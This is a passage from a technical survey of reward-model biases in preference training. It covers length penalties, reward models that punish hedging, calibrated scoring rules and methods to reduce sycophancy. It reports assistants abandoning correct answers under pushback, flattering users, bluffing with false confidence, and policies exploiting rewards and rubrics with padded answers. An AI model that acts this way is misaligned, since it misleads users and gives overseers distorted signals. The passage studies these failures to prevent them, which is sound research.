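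These win rates come from judges that may favour longer responses, so some of the apparent loss could be an artefact of that bias. To account for this, *ODIN* (2024), a paper from NVIDIA and the University of Maryland, plots quality against average response length for many training runs and compares methods at the same length. At equal length, a plain length penalty with a tuned α improved on ordinary training. Any team can use this method with a few checkpoints whose responses differ in average length.

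### Separate outputs for length and quality

The main proposal in *ODIN* is to stop the reward model from mixing length into its score in the first place. The model gets two output layers, which produce a quality score and a length score, and the usual Bradley-Terry loss applies to their sum. Training adds two more terms:

|corr(quality score, length)| − corr(length score, length)

|w_quality · w_length|

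The first makes the quality score uncorrelated with length and the length score strongly correlated with length. The second pushes the weight vectors of the two layers towards a right angle. After training, developers discard the length score and run reinforcement learning on the quality score alone, so they don't have to tune α.

The researchers tested the two-output version on about 22,000 human comparisons with a 7-billion-parameter model. The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to about 0.01, and accuracy fell from 70.1% to 69.2%. At equal length, GPT-4 preferred the resulting policies to those trained with a plain penalty, although the researchers ran fewer experiments with the penalty. Eight college students also compared policies matched for length and preferred the two-output version at all three lengths tested, by a larger margin for longer answers.

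A reward model whose scores have zero correlation with length can still favor the longer of two answers to the same prompt, because the correlation is computed across answers to many different prompts. When people had preferred the shorter answer, the corrected model agreed with them only 45.4% of the time, up from 39.3% before the correction. When they had preferred the longer one, it agreed 82.4% of the time. People preferred the longer answer in 66% of test pairs, so these rates imply that the corrected model chose it in about 73%, more often than people did. Teams should therefore check accuracy separately on pairs where the shorter answer is better.

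### A small model that soaks up shortcuts

Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, used a second model instead of a second output. They combined the two models as a product of experts, which multiplies their outputs (or adds the logarithms). The main expert has 7 billion parameters. The other has 560 million, a higher learning rate, and inputs with random noise added, which obscures the text's meaning but not its length. The two train together on the comparisons. If the small expert can already predict a choice from length, training pushes the main expert less toward the same shortcut. Reinforcement learning then uses only the main expert.

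With one of the policies, ordinary PPO lengthened answers by 34%, while the new method lengthened them by 14%. On a second set of prompts, the increases were 36% and 16%. Human judges preferred the new method's answers to those from ordinary PPO 57% of the time, with ties counted as half, in a sample the researchers describe as limited.

Nothing in this method refers to length, so the small expert could in principle also absorb other shallow habits, such as stock phrases, or simple signals that are good evidence of quality. The main expert still learned some of the length bias. Depending on the base model, the correlation between its scores and length fell from 0.39 to 0.30, from 0.28 to 0.22, or from 0.18 to 0.15.

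### When a long answer needs its length

In *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from the answer's length alone. The predicted score rose almost linearly up to about 100 tokens, then flattened, and in some cases dipped slightly. A linear length penalty doesn't fit this curve, because it assumes that every extra token adds the same undeserved reward.

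This matters a lot for answers that have to be long. Suppose a user asks how to change a flat tyre. One answer covers every step in 400 tokens. Another takes 100 tokens but leaves out loosening the wheel nuts before jacking up the car. The reward model adds 0.005 points per token for the first 100 tokens and nothing after that, so both answers get a bonus of 0.5. A team that has measured the bias on short answers sets α to 0.005.

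| Answer | Quality | Length bonus | Reward | After linear penalty | After removing the actual bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, 400 tokens | 2.8 | 0.5 | 3.3 | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Incomplete, 100 tokens | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The complete answer led by 1.3 points before the correction and trails by 0.2 after it. At β = 0.1, training would divide its odds against the incomplete answer by about 7. The same α would be exactly right for a question like "What is the capital of Australia?", where the padded and direct answers are both under 100 tokens.

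Zhao and colleagues use their fitted curve to correct the reward model. They alternate every eight steps between updating a small network, which predicts the reward from length, and training the reward model on the usual loss plus the correlation between its scores and that prediction. The results below are for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. For the win rates, GPT-4 compared each trained policy with the starting policy, and the rates were statistically adjusted for length. For DPO, the researchers relabelled 8,000 pairs with each reward model's choices.

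| Reward model | Accuracy when the longer answer is better | Accuracy when the shorter is better | Best-of-8: win rate (tokens) | DPO: win rate (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 80.7% | 56.9% | 68.3% (148) | 58.6% (254) |
| Linear penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 69.2% (144) | 57.7% (227) |
| Two outputs | 78.6% | 59.5% | 71.4% (115) | 58.9% (244) |
| Fitted curve | 73.6% | 65.7% | 72.6% (125) | 62.2% (174) |

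The fitted curve did best, but the linear penalty it was compared with was evidently weak, since it moved the accuracies by only a point or two. A larger α would have moved them further. The researchers did not run PPO because of the compute it requires, so how the corrected model performs under heavier optimization is unknown. They acknowledge that people often prefer detailed answers and sometimes ask for them, so the right correlation between reward and length may not be zero.

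### Some reward models prefer short answers

Corrections can look better on the data they were built for than on other data. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) measured the correlation between score and length on RM-Bench, a public test set. The correlation was 0.53 for a conventional reward model and 0.47 for the best corrected one, which is still a strong bias.

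Reward models can also be biased toward short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five types of reward model on choosing between correct and incorrect solutions to school mathematics problems. Some of the correct solutions were concise, and others were verbose rewrites with the same answer, at least two to three times as long. DeBERTa, the oldest model type, was right 84% of the time when the correct solution was verbose and 50% when it was concise. The four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. One based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama was right 81% of the time with concise solutions and 56% with verbose ones. A correction that removes the length signal raised its accuracy on verbose solutions to 75.5% without lowering accuracy on concise ones.

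Adding a length penalty to that Llama model would have made it worse on these problems. So before choosing α, a team should have a language model pad about a hundred good answers, then score both versions with the reward model. If the padded versions don't score higher, the reward model isn't the reason answers are getting longer.

### A length term for direct preference optimization

In DPO, the length penalty can go into the loss. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual objective with reward r − α · length. Its optimal policy is the familiar exponential one, and solving for r gives

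r = β log(π/π_ref) + β log Z + α · length

They put this into the Bradley-Terry formula for a chosen and a rejected answer. The term with Z cancels, which leaves the ordinary DPO loss with one addition inside the sigmoid:

α · (length of chosen − length of rejected)

The length penalty changes how much the model learns from each pair. In ordinary DPO, every pair starts with a weight of 0.5. With α = 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer than the rejected one starts at 0.27, because length already accounts for part of the preference in the loss, while one whose chosen answer is 100 tokens shorter starts at 0.73. The change takes about one line of code and adds essentially no computation.

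The researchers tested it on a 2.8-billion-parameter model. In the dialogue data, chosen answers averaged 80 tokens and rejected ones 76, but ordinary DPO produced answers about twice as long as either. With the new term, lengths stayed close to the starting model's. GPT-4's preferences, which tend to favour longer answers, did not change significantly at a given β.

The larger benefit was that the length term allowed a smaller β. Ordinary DPO can also keep answers short with a β of 0.5, but the model then learns less of everything else. Runs with the length term and a much smaller β had the same average length as the β = 0.5 runs, and their win rates were better by close to 20% on dialogue and 15% on summaries. Among the length corrections, adding this term probably gives the most benefit for the effort, at least for a team that already uses DPO.

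It doesn't stop overoptimization, though. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters on Reddit summaries with DPO and two related methods, at seven values of β. Win rates rose and then fell as KL grew, and the law that Gao and colleagues found for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well. In runs with a loose KL limit, win rates often peaked after a quarter of the training data.

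Adding the length term changed the curve of win rate against KL but did not remove the decline, and may have made it worse. At low KL, the regularized model did worse than the ordinary one. Length is evidently one of several things that DPO can exploit. The researchers found that length explained more of what the model had learned when the model was small or the KL limit was tight. They suggest that a model with limited capacity learns the simplest features first. If so, small models need the length term most, and a tight KL limit is a poor substitute for it.

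### Length penalties when answers can be checked

Most recent work on length penalties concerns reasoning models, which write long chains of working before they answer. A common reward, described in *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), is

1 − γ · length if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

As long as γ · length stays below 1, any correct answer scores higher than any wrong one, regardless of length, so the mistake in the tyre example can't happen here. A chat assistant trained on a reward model has no such protection, so a penalty that works well in a reasoning recipe may not be safe to use there.

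Even with the protection, this reward often lowers accuracy. One likely reason is that standard GRPO subtracts the average reward for the prompt and then divides by the standard deviation. If eight answers are all correct, four with 500 tokens and four with 1,000, and γ is 0.0001, the rewards are 0.95 and 0.90, which become +1 and −1. Training then discourages the longer correct answers as strongly as it would discourage wrong answers in a group that was half right. A smaller γ gives the same values, because the standard deviation shrinks with it.

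*DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, attributes the loss of accuracy to optimization problems of this general kind rather than to the crudeness of the penalty. The penalty in *DLER* is itself crude, cutting off any answer that exceeds a length limit. Among other training changes, the method normalizes rewards over the whole batch instead of one prompt at a time. If the batch's rewards have a standard deviation of 0.5, the advantages in the example shrink from ±1 to ±0.05. The paper reports outputs over 70% shorter, with higher accuracy than earlier shortening methods.

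Two other designs target the length penalty more precisely, and both need a known correct answer. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) compares each correct answer's length with the average for correct answers to the same question, and applies a larger penalty on easy questions. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measures how much each reasoning step raises the model's probability of reaching the correct answer, then puts most of the penalty on the steps that contribute least. It reports reasoning 64% shorter and accuracy 5.7% higher than the base model's.

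Reasoning can also be too short. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that accuracy in mathematics and coding peaked at an intermediate length across several models and methods of controlling length. Beyond that length, a model's most common answer often kept improving, but its individual answers varied more.

There is less evidence for open-ended writing. *Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) subtracted 0.5 times the fraction of the maximum length used from the reward. This worked well on a yes-or-no task about stories, but the researchers suspect that the penalty would be hard to balance for long-form writing. The most relevant result for chat is from *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, which rescales rewards relative to the group of answers to the same prompt. On the benchmark where standard GRPO doubled the length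 of answers, this method raised the score from 77.2 to 92.8 while average length rose only from 1,171 to 1,178 tokens. The result is impressive if other groups can reproduce it.

### Length growth that no reward model causes

The way training averages its loss can also make answers longer. The original form of GRPO averages each answer's loss over its own tokens, so an answer's total weight doesn't depend on its length, but each token in a longer answer counts for less. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −1, each token is weighted by −0.01 in a 100-token answer and by −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Training therefore discourages the long wrong answer less strongly per token, and over many updates wrong answers can become longer. The effect is reversed for correct answers, because training reinforces short ones more strongly per token.

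The reward for both wrong answers was identical, so a better reward model, an ensemble or a corrected length score would not stop the drift. The fix is to divide every answer's summed loss by the same constant, such as the maximum length, instead of by its own length. A team can tell whether the loss or the reward is causing the drift by plotting the lengths of good and bad answers separately during training. If mainly the low-reward answers are growing, the team should check the loss before changing the reward.

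### Shorter answers that sound too sure

Lamparth and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with GRPO against an 8-billion-parameter reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but it also made the model express more confidence and lowered its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, and the pattern held over four random seeds, so the penalty was almost certainly the cause.

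A plausible explanation is that expressing doubt adds tokens, which increases the length penalty. At 4 points per 100 tokens, an eight-token phrase such as "I'm not completely sure about this, but" lowers the reward by 0.32 points. With the KL coefficient of 0.02 used in these runs, the exponential formula implies that the optimal policy would divide the odds of including the phrase by e¹⁶, or about 9 million, unless the reward model offset some of that penalty. A 600-step run won't reach that optimum, but it will move toward it.

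Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a team that checked only multiple-choice scores would have missed the damage. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published methods for correcting biases in preference learning and found that none had enough reported evidence to show it removed one bias without creating another.

### Whether reward models punish hedging

The best direct measurement, from *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), suggests that reward models penalize hedging. The paper compared reward-model scores for plain statements, statements with "strengtheners" that express certainty, and statements with "weakeners" that express doubt.

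| Kind of statement | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 |
| With a strengthener | 0.82 |
| With a weakener | −1.86 |

Plain statements score 5.9 points higher than doubtful ones, so even at β = 1, the optimal policy would divide the odds of a doubtful statement against a plain one by about 360. Human annotators also disfavoured weakeners, though they had no preference for strengtheners, so reward models trained on such labels will tend to share the bias. The same study found that RLHF models used more strengtheners than weakeners, whereas base and instruction-tuned models did the reverse.

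If a statement is true and well known, the plain version is better, so these scores don't prove that the reward model is wrong. But when the same 5.9 points apply to questions that the language model can't answer, the reward trains it to bluff.

Rewards that count errors can have the opposite effect, since a vague claim is hard to mark as false. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026) trains a model to write detailed image captions, with a judge that checks individual claims against the picture. Its developers expected the model to escape through phrases like "possibly" or "A or B", and took two precautions. The judge counts hedging as an error when the image clearly settles the matter. The final reward also shrinks with the number of ambiguous phrases:

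R · exp(−c · max(0, n − n_free))

Here n is the number of such phrases, and n_free is an allowance that depends on the caption's length. If the allowance is 2 and c = 0.2, a caption with five ambiguous phrases keeps 55% of its reward. The allowance is a good idea because it leaves room for ordinary uncertainty. But the formula doesn't measure whether a given "possibly" was justified. Only the judge can check that, because it has the image.

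The kind of reward determines whether a model is likely to hedge too little or too much. A team using a reward model trained on human preferences should assume, until it has checked, that the reward model already penalizes hedging too heavily. Adding another penalty would reinforce that bias. A team whose reward counts errors has more reason to worry about evasive answers.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

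A flat penalty charges the same for a justified doubt as for a needless one. A *proper scoring rule* is a formula that gives the highest expected score for stating one's true probability of being right, so it can discourage both bluffing and needless doubt. The best known is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome c, where c is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A suitable reward is

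c − (p − c)²

The first term is there for a reason. With the squared term alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving a wrong answer and stating 0% confidence. If the true chance of being right is q, the average reward works out to

q² − (p − q)²

This is highest when p = q, and it rises as the model becomes more accurate.

Suppose a plain answer counts as 95% confident and "I think it's Canberra" counts as 60%. The table compares this rule with one that gives one point for a correct answer and subtracts a flat 0.2 for any hedge.

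| True chance of being right | Flat penalty: plain | Flat penalty: hedged | Scoring rule: plain | Scoring rule: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |

Under the flat penalty, the plain answer always gets a higher reward than the hedged one, so the model learns never to hedge. Under the scoring rule, the plain answer gets the higher reward only when the model's chance of being correct is above 77.5%, halfway between the two stated confidences.

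The rule works only for questions with checkable answers, and the habit may or may not carry over to advice or opinion. Each hedging phrase also needs an agreed probability, and users may not read "I think" as 60%. In the least ambiguous version, the model states a percentage during training.

The scoring rule's reward always lies between −1 and 1, so adding it to a reward model that subtracts 5.9 points for expressing doubt cannot offset the penalty. On questions where a team uses the scoring rule, it should either drop the preference score or first remove that score's bias against hedging.

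None of the studies above trains the same chat assistant with and without a hedging penalty and counts how many needless and how many justified hedges the penalty removes. *ClaimDiff-RL* deals with captions, and its main comparisons change the whole reward at once, so they can't isolate the effect of the ambiguity penalty. A flat penalty and a calibration reward also haven't been compared directly in an ordinary chat pipeline.

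A small team could run a useful version of that test with a few hundred factual questions, sampling the starting model 16 times on each. A hedge is needless on questions where all 16 answers are right and justified on those where only about half are. Counting hedges in both groups before and after training would show whether a penalty had made the assistant clearer or just more likely to guess.

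## Experiments that lower the reward for sycophancy

Sycophancy is harder to penalize than length because a program can count words but often can't tell whether agreement is sycophantic without knowing whether the user is right. Researchers have tried subtracting a sycophancy score from the reward, retraining the reward model on comparisons in which the flattering answer loses, and rewarding answers that are more common than expected. These experiments are narrower than the training runs on length, and their results depend on which kind of sycophancy they measure.

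### Four tests and their blind spots

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, designed four tests that later work still uses.

| Test | What the user does | What counts as sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback | Asks for comments on a text and says they like or dislike it | The comments become more positive or negative to match |
| Pushback | Replies "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" | The assistant abandons a correct answer |
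| Answer | Suggests an answer but adds that they aren't sure | Accuracy moves with the suggestion |
| Mimicry | Attributes a famous poem to the wrong poet | The analysis repeats the mistake without correcting it |

All five assistants in the study, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, were sycophantic to some degree. When challenged, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Accuracy fell by up to 27% when a user tentatively suggested a wrong answer.

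The feedback test checks whether an assistant's comments on a text change when the user says they like or dislike it, so it needs no correct answer. A judge model measures how often the comments are more positive than those the assistant gives when the user states no opinion. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, ran the test on Starling-LM, an open 7-billion-parameter model. Its comments became more positive for 70% of the poems the user said they liked and 7% of those they said they disliked, a gap of 63 points.

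These scores can improve for the wrong reasons. An assistant that praises every poem equally highly shows no gap in feedback between poems the user likes and dislikes, and one that never changes its answer gets a perfect score under pushback, even if the user has found a real mistake. SycEval, a later benchmark, therefore distinguishes *regressive* changes (from a right answer to a wrong one) from *progressive* changes (from a wrong answer to a right one).

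Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, label the user's claim before judging the reply. They count agreement as a failure only when the claim calls for correction, and they count strongly challenging a valid claim as "inappropriate pushback". Their automated grader agreed with the majority of three human labellers on 92% of 299 examples, but the labellers were the researchers themselves.

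### What people reward when they compare answers

To test whether human preferences favour sycophancy, Sharma and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset. GPT-4 marked how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

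Matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which response was preferred, but no single feature changed a response's probability of winning by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that probability. However, training with a small β can greatly amplify even a weak preference, as the earlier example of a 60% preference showed.

The regression doesn't separate deserved agreement from undeserved agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tried to separate the two using about 42,000 graded examples from three datasets. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable of two answers was preferred than the less agreeable one.

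| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is therefore harmless, because the user was right. The researchers conclude that the overall effect is weak, and in every dataset the two answers were most often equally agreeable. But when they differed in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, the more agreeable answer was preferred about 59% of the time, which is a concern if the preference extends to false claims.

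Chatbot Arena has the worst figure in the table, +23.4 points for invalid moral or interpersonal claims. Its voters judge answers to their own prompts, whereas the crowdworkers for HH-RLHF only imagined that they had written the prompts. This fits the conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that using a judge other than the prompt's author would reduce the bias, although the datasets differ in many other ways. A team can make the same table from its own comparisons and reweight those behind the worst rows before training.

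### Optimizing against a real preference model

Sharma and colleagues also used the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They optimized against it with best-of-n sampling, up to n = 32, and tracked sycophancy during Claude 2's reinforcement learning.

With the same preference model, best-of-n sampling reduced answer sycophancy and mimicry but increased feedback sycophancy, while reinforcement learning increased both feedback sycophancy and mimicry. The starting models and prompts also differed, but the opposite changes in mimicry are a good reason not to assume that a best-of-n experiment predicts the results of a training run.

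Sharma and colleagues inserted a user request for truthful answers, and an assistant reply accepting it, before each conversation that the preference model scored. With this prefix, best-of-n consistently selected less sycophantic answers than it did with the unmodified preference model. A team whose reward model reads whole conversations can try this in an afternoon, but a small reward model may well ignore the prefix. Sharma and colleagues did not run reinforcement learning with it.

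Another experiment used 266 common misconceptions, each paired with a persuasive answer that endorsed it. The preference model scored these endorsements above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the endorsements, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. Much of the apparent reward for agreement may therefore be a reward for explanation, so a fair test should compare agreeing answers with equally detailed corrections.

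Finally, the researchers prompted a model to be sycophantic and sampled 4,096 answers to each misconception. On the hardest misconceptions, the answer the preference model scored highest was sycophantic about 75% of the time. A perfect scorer, which always ranks truthful answers above sycophantic ones, reduced this only to about 25%, presumably because none of the samples in the remaining cases were truthful.

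### Sycophancy that is there before preference training

That remaining 25% comes from the policy rather than the reward. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured how sycophantic three open models were at each stage of training. The models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) have 3 to 8 billion parameters, and their developers had released intermediate checkpoints. The table averages the three models' scores, with higher numbers meaning more sycophancy.

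| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning a correct answer under pushback | 67.8% | 54.9% | 52.3% | 52.1% |
| Sharing the user's opinions | 71.7% | 85.4% | 88.5% | 92.9% |
| Validating the user in personal advice | 47.2% | 78.3% | 78.6% | 78.4% |

Supervised fine-tuning changed sycophancy the most, and sometimes reduced it. Preference training increased sycophancy in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Later training without human preferences can also affect sycophancy. OLMo 3's score for sharing opinions rose from 81.8% to 93.5% in its final training stage, which used automatically checked rewards.

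Yang and colleagues conclude that fixes aimed only at preference training may not be enough, which is probably right for models like these. But all three models were trained with DPO or a closely related method, and the reward could have a much larger effect in PPO with a small β.

A reward correction can still reduce sycophancy that a policy has inherited, provided it makes agreeing with a false claim score lower than correcting the claim. Removing flattery from the supervised examples is more direct, and a team should measure sycophancy in its fine-tuned checkpoint before deciding where to focus.

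### A penalty from inside the reward model

Papadatos and Freedman get their sycophancy score from the reward model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers as it processes an answer. They fit a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of these activations, to tell sycophantic answers from others.

The probe needs surprisingly few examples, 398 in all:

- 100 multiple-choice questions about opinions on language research, where agreeing with the user counts as sycophantic.
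- 100 questions about whether a film review is positive, where only agreement with a *wrong* user counts.
- 106 answers to open-ended questions, such as whether to accept that 2 + 2 = 5 if it makes someone happy.
- 92 comments on poems, either matching the user's stated opinion or staying neutral.

The film reviews are important. With the opinion questions alone, the probe learned to penalize every kind of agreement, including agreement with true statements.

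The probe's input is the activations at the chosen letter for a multiple-choice answer, or their average over all the words for a longer one. During fitting, a sigmoid turns a weighted sum of these activations into a probability. Papadatos and Freedman then remove the sigmoid, leaving a score S that is positive for answers the probe classifies as sycophantic and negative for others. The chosen probe classified 94% of held-out examples correctly.

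The corrected reward is

R̂ = R − λS

To choose λ, the researchers generated 32 comments on each of a set of poems, with no user opinion in the prompt. They measured the standard deviation of R and of S among the 32 comments, averaged both over the poems, and set

λ · (average standard deviation of S) = 0.75 · (average standard deviation of R)

If the reward R has a standard deviation of 2 points and the sycophancy score S has a standard deviation of 3, then λ is 0.5. A comment one standard deviation more sycophantic than average therefore loses 1.5 points, or three quarters of a standard deviation of reward. By contrast, Shapira and colleagues' closed-form penalty subtracts the same amount from every answer that endorses a false belief.

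Papadatos and Freedman did not measure how much the penalty lowers quality, but a rough calculation is possible. If R and S are uncorrelated and normally distributed, the corrected reward has a correlation with the original of 1/√(1 + 0.75²), or 0.8. Best-of-32 then achieves 80% of its usual gain in the original reward, about what best-of-13 achieves without a penalty. That loss would be acceptable in exchange for a large drop in sycophancy, but not if the probe mostly detects something else, such as warmth.

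In the main test, the open model OpenChat-3.5 commented on 300 poems, and a 13-billion-parameter reward model called UltraRM selected the best of up to 32 comments. As the number of comments to choose from rose, the gap between feedback on liked and disliked poems grew under the original reward and shrank under the reward with the penalty. With a different reward model, Starling-RM, the gap already shrank under the original reward, and the penalty made it shrink faster. Because not every reward model has the problem, developers should test for it before adding the penalty.

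The experiment used best-of-32 sampling, which moves at most 2.5 nats from the starting policy and can only choose among answers that policy already writes. A policy trained with reinforcement learning can develop new phrasings that flatter the user and still get a low probe score. Papadatos and Freedman cite evidence that probes can be brittle. To check for this problem, a team could fit a second probe on different examples, keep it out of the reward, and watch whether the two probes' scores diverge during training.

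The evidence for transfer is also weak. The probe did give higher scores to sycophantic answers on held-out political questions, but the researchers tested behaviour only on poem feedback, and the probe's training data included feedback on other poems. The non-sycophantic comments in that data were neutral, so the penalty might narrow the gap by making all feedback bland. Checking whether good poems still got better comments than bad ones would have settled this.

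### Retraining on flattering answers that lose

Another approach changes what the reward model learns. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) studied five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They first measured each one with *counterfactual pairs*, two versions of an answer that differ mainly in the feature being tested.

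Asking a language model to make an answer more flattering can also change its style. The researchers therefore had GPT-4o rewrite each answer to add flattery, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original, so that both versions had been rewritten by GPT-4o. To test flattery, they used 100 questions that contained an opinion, such as whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Three people judged each pair.

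People chose the flattering version about half the time, and four open reward models chose it slightly less often on average. But the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of pairs because they favoured flattery on different questions. Random choices would disagree on 50%, so the reward models had learned very little about when people welcome an agreeable tone. Three commercial language models acting as judges chose flattery too often, about 75% to 85% of the time.

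Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected the reward models using training pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted habit. They rewrote the rejected answer to include the habit, then trained the models to prefer the original chosen answer. This worked well for vagueness and jargon, where disagreement with people fell by about 23 points and 17 points respectively. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed.

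With 500 added pairs for flattery, the reward models chose the flattering version 7.9 points less often, but their disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The researchers call this overcorrection, since the models had already favoured flattery less than people did. That may be right, but the test was too small to tell, because the 95% interval for the change in disagreement runs from −11 to +19 points.

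The design of the pairs may also have contributed. The flattering answer always lost, so the pairs couldn't teach the reward model when agreement is appropriate. The flattery was also added to answers that had already lost, so the reward model could often rank the pair correctly by quality alone. A better set would include pairs of the same answer with and without flattery, and pairs in which the user is right and the agreeing answer wins.

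If human preferences are part of the cause of sycophancy, they are also a flawed standard, and a reward model that scores flattery lower than people do may be an improvement. Measuring the effect on users would require training a policy, which this study did not do.

### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

In *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026) used reinforcement learning but replaced the reward model with a reward based on the Bayesian Truth Serum, a survey scoring method that the economist Dražen Prelec published in 2004. The method gives higher scores to answers that are more common than the group predicted. The reasoning is that someone who sincerely holds a view should expect others to underestimate how common it is.

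In training, the group consists of 64 answers that the policy samples to one true-or-false question, with the user's opinion in the prompt. Each answer also predicts what percentage of people would say "true". Its reward is

log(actual share giving this answer / predicted share) + prediction score

The predicted share is a geometric mean over the group. The prediction score is higher when an answer's prediction is closer to the actual shares. The formula does not use the correct answer.

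Suppose 40% of the answers follow the user, 60% don't, and all make the same prediction. Their prediction scores are then equal, so only the first term matters.

| Predicted share following the user | First term for following the user | First term for not following |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | −0.22 | +0.18 |
| 30% | +0.29 | −0.15 |

If the group underestimates sycophancy (second row), sycophantic answers earn a higher reward until the group's predictions catch up. Mytsyk and colleagues expected this, and sycophancy did rise temporarily in four of their five runs with this family of rewards. They prove that honest answers earn more on average in a very large group, but they don't prove that training will therefore reduce sycophancy.

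In the main experiment, SmolLM3 was trained on 800 questions and tested on another 100, with and without the user's opinion. The share of answers that changed when the opinion was included fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy with the opinion rose from 80% to 93%. Accuracy without the opinion fell by 2 points, which is within the noise for 100 questions.

The method was less successful on the other four base models. For three of them, the true-or-false test showed no clear improvement when the prompt asked only for an answer. The fourth, Phi-3, began giving the same answer to every question, which counts as zero sycophancy because the answer never changes. The researchers noticed this from the model's accuracy and picked an earlier checkpoint by hand. Each run used a single random seed.

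It is also unclear why the method works. Training on the prediction score alone, which doesn't depend on the answer given, reduced changed answers by 14 points, compared with 19 for the full reward. Mytsyk and colleagues suggest that the wording of the prompt may by itself discourage agreement.

For most small teams, ordinary fine-tuning on synthetic examples is a better choice than the Truth Serum. The right answer in these examples doesn't depend on the user's opinion. This fine-tuning reduced changed answers to 1% with about one eightieth of the Truth Serum's training compute. It needs correct answers to the training questions, but true-or-false datasets usually include them. The Truth Serum is worth considering only when those answers are missing, and its current form can't score open-ended conversation.

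### Transfer and overcorrection

Reducing one kind of sycophancy often doesn't reduce another. Papadatos and Freedman report that Wei and colleagues had earlier used synthetic examples about language research to reduce agreement on that topic by 20% on average, with no such improvement on politics or philosophy. The 1% result above doesn't contradict this, because its test questions were of the same type as the training questions.

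Changing the prompt can undo a fix. Mytsyk and colleagues also tested pinpoint tuning, which adjusts only the parts of a network most responsible for sycophancy, here 32 attention heads. It did well with the prompt used in training. When the prompt also asked for a percentage, accuracy fell by 12 points with the user's opinion present and by 15 without it. A team should therefore test feedback, pushback and false claims separately, in formats absent from the training data.

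Overcorrection has received much less attention, and the usual tests can miss it. Suppose a fix lowers an assistant's agreement with mistaken users from 40% to 10%, and its agreement with users who are right from 95% to 60%. A sycophancy benchmark would show a large improvement, but if 80% of users' claims are right, the share of wrong responses rises from 12% to 34%. The fix would reduce total errors only if users were wrong more than about 54% of the time. A team might still reasonably accept some needless disagreement to avoid endorsing a dangerous medical claim.

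The Truth Serum experiments could easily miss this problem. Their main score counts any change of answer as sycophancy, even a change from wrong to right. Mytsyk and colleagues also trained and tested the method on five-turn conversations, where all five base models held their positions longer with it. But no user in those conversations correctly points out a mistake, so a model that was merely stubborn would also do well.

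Bhattacharjee and colleagues define inappropriate pushback, but their new test set, SycoDrift, labels its claims as invalid, contested or unverifiable, so anyone using it to check for overcorrection has to add true claims. A simple way is to write each test question twice, once with the user stating the correct answer and once with the user stating a plausible wrong one. Pushback can be tested the same way if some conversations start with a mistake for the user to correct. The assistant should agree only in the version where the user is right. If a penalty lowers agreement equally in both versions, the assistant has learned to disagree more often whether or not the user is right.

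## Training with rubric-based grading

A team can penalize sycophantic agreement without also punishing honest agreement only if it knows whether the user is right. A rubric can include that information. It is a list of criteria, often written for one prompt, that an LLM judge marks as met or not. One criterion might be "corrects the user's belief that Sydney is the capital". In training experiments, rubrics have worked better than a single overall score from a judge. But studies from 2026 show that policies learn to exploit rubrics too, often by writing much longer answers that mention everything a rubric might ask for.

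### How a rubric becomes a reward

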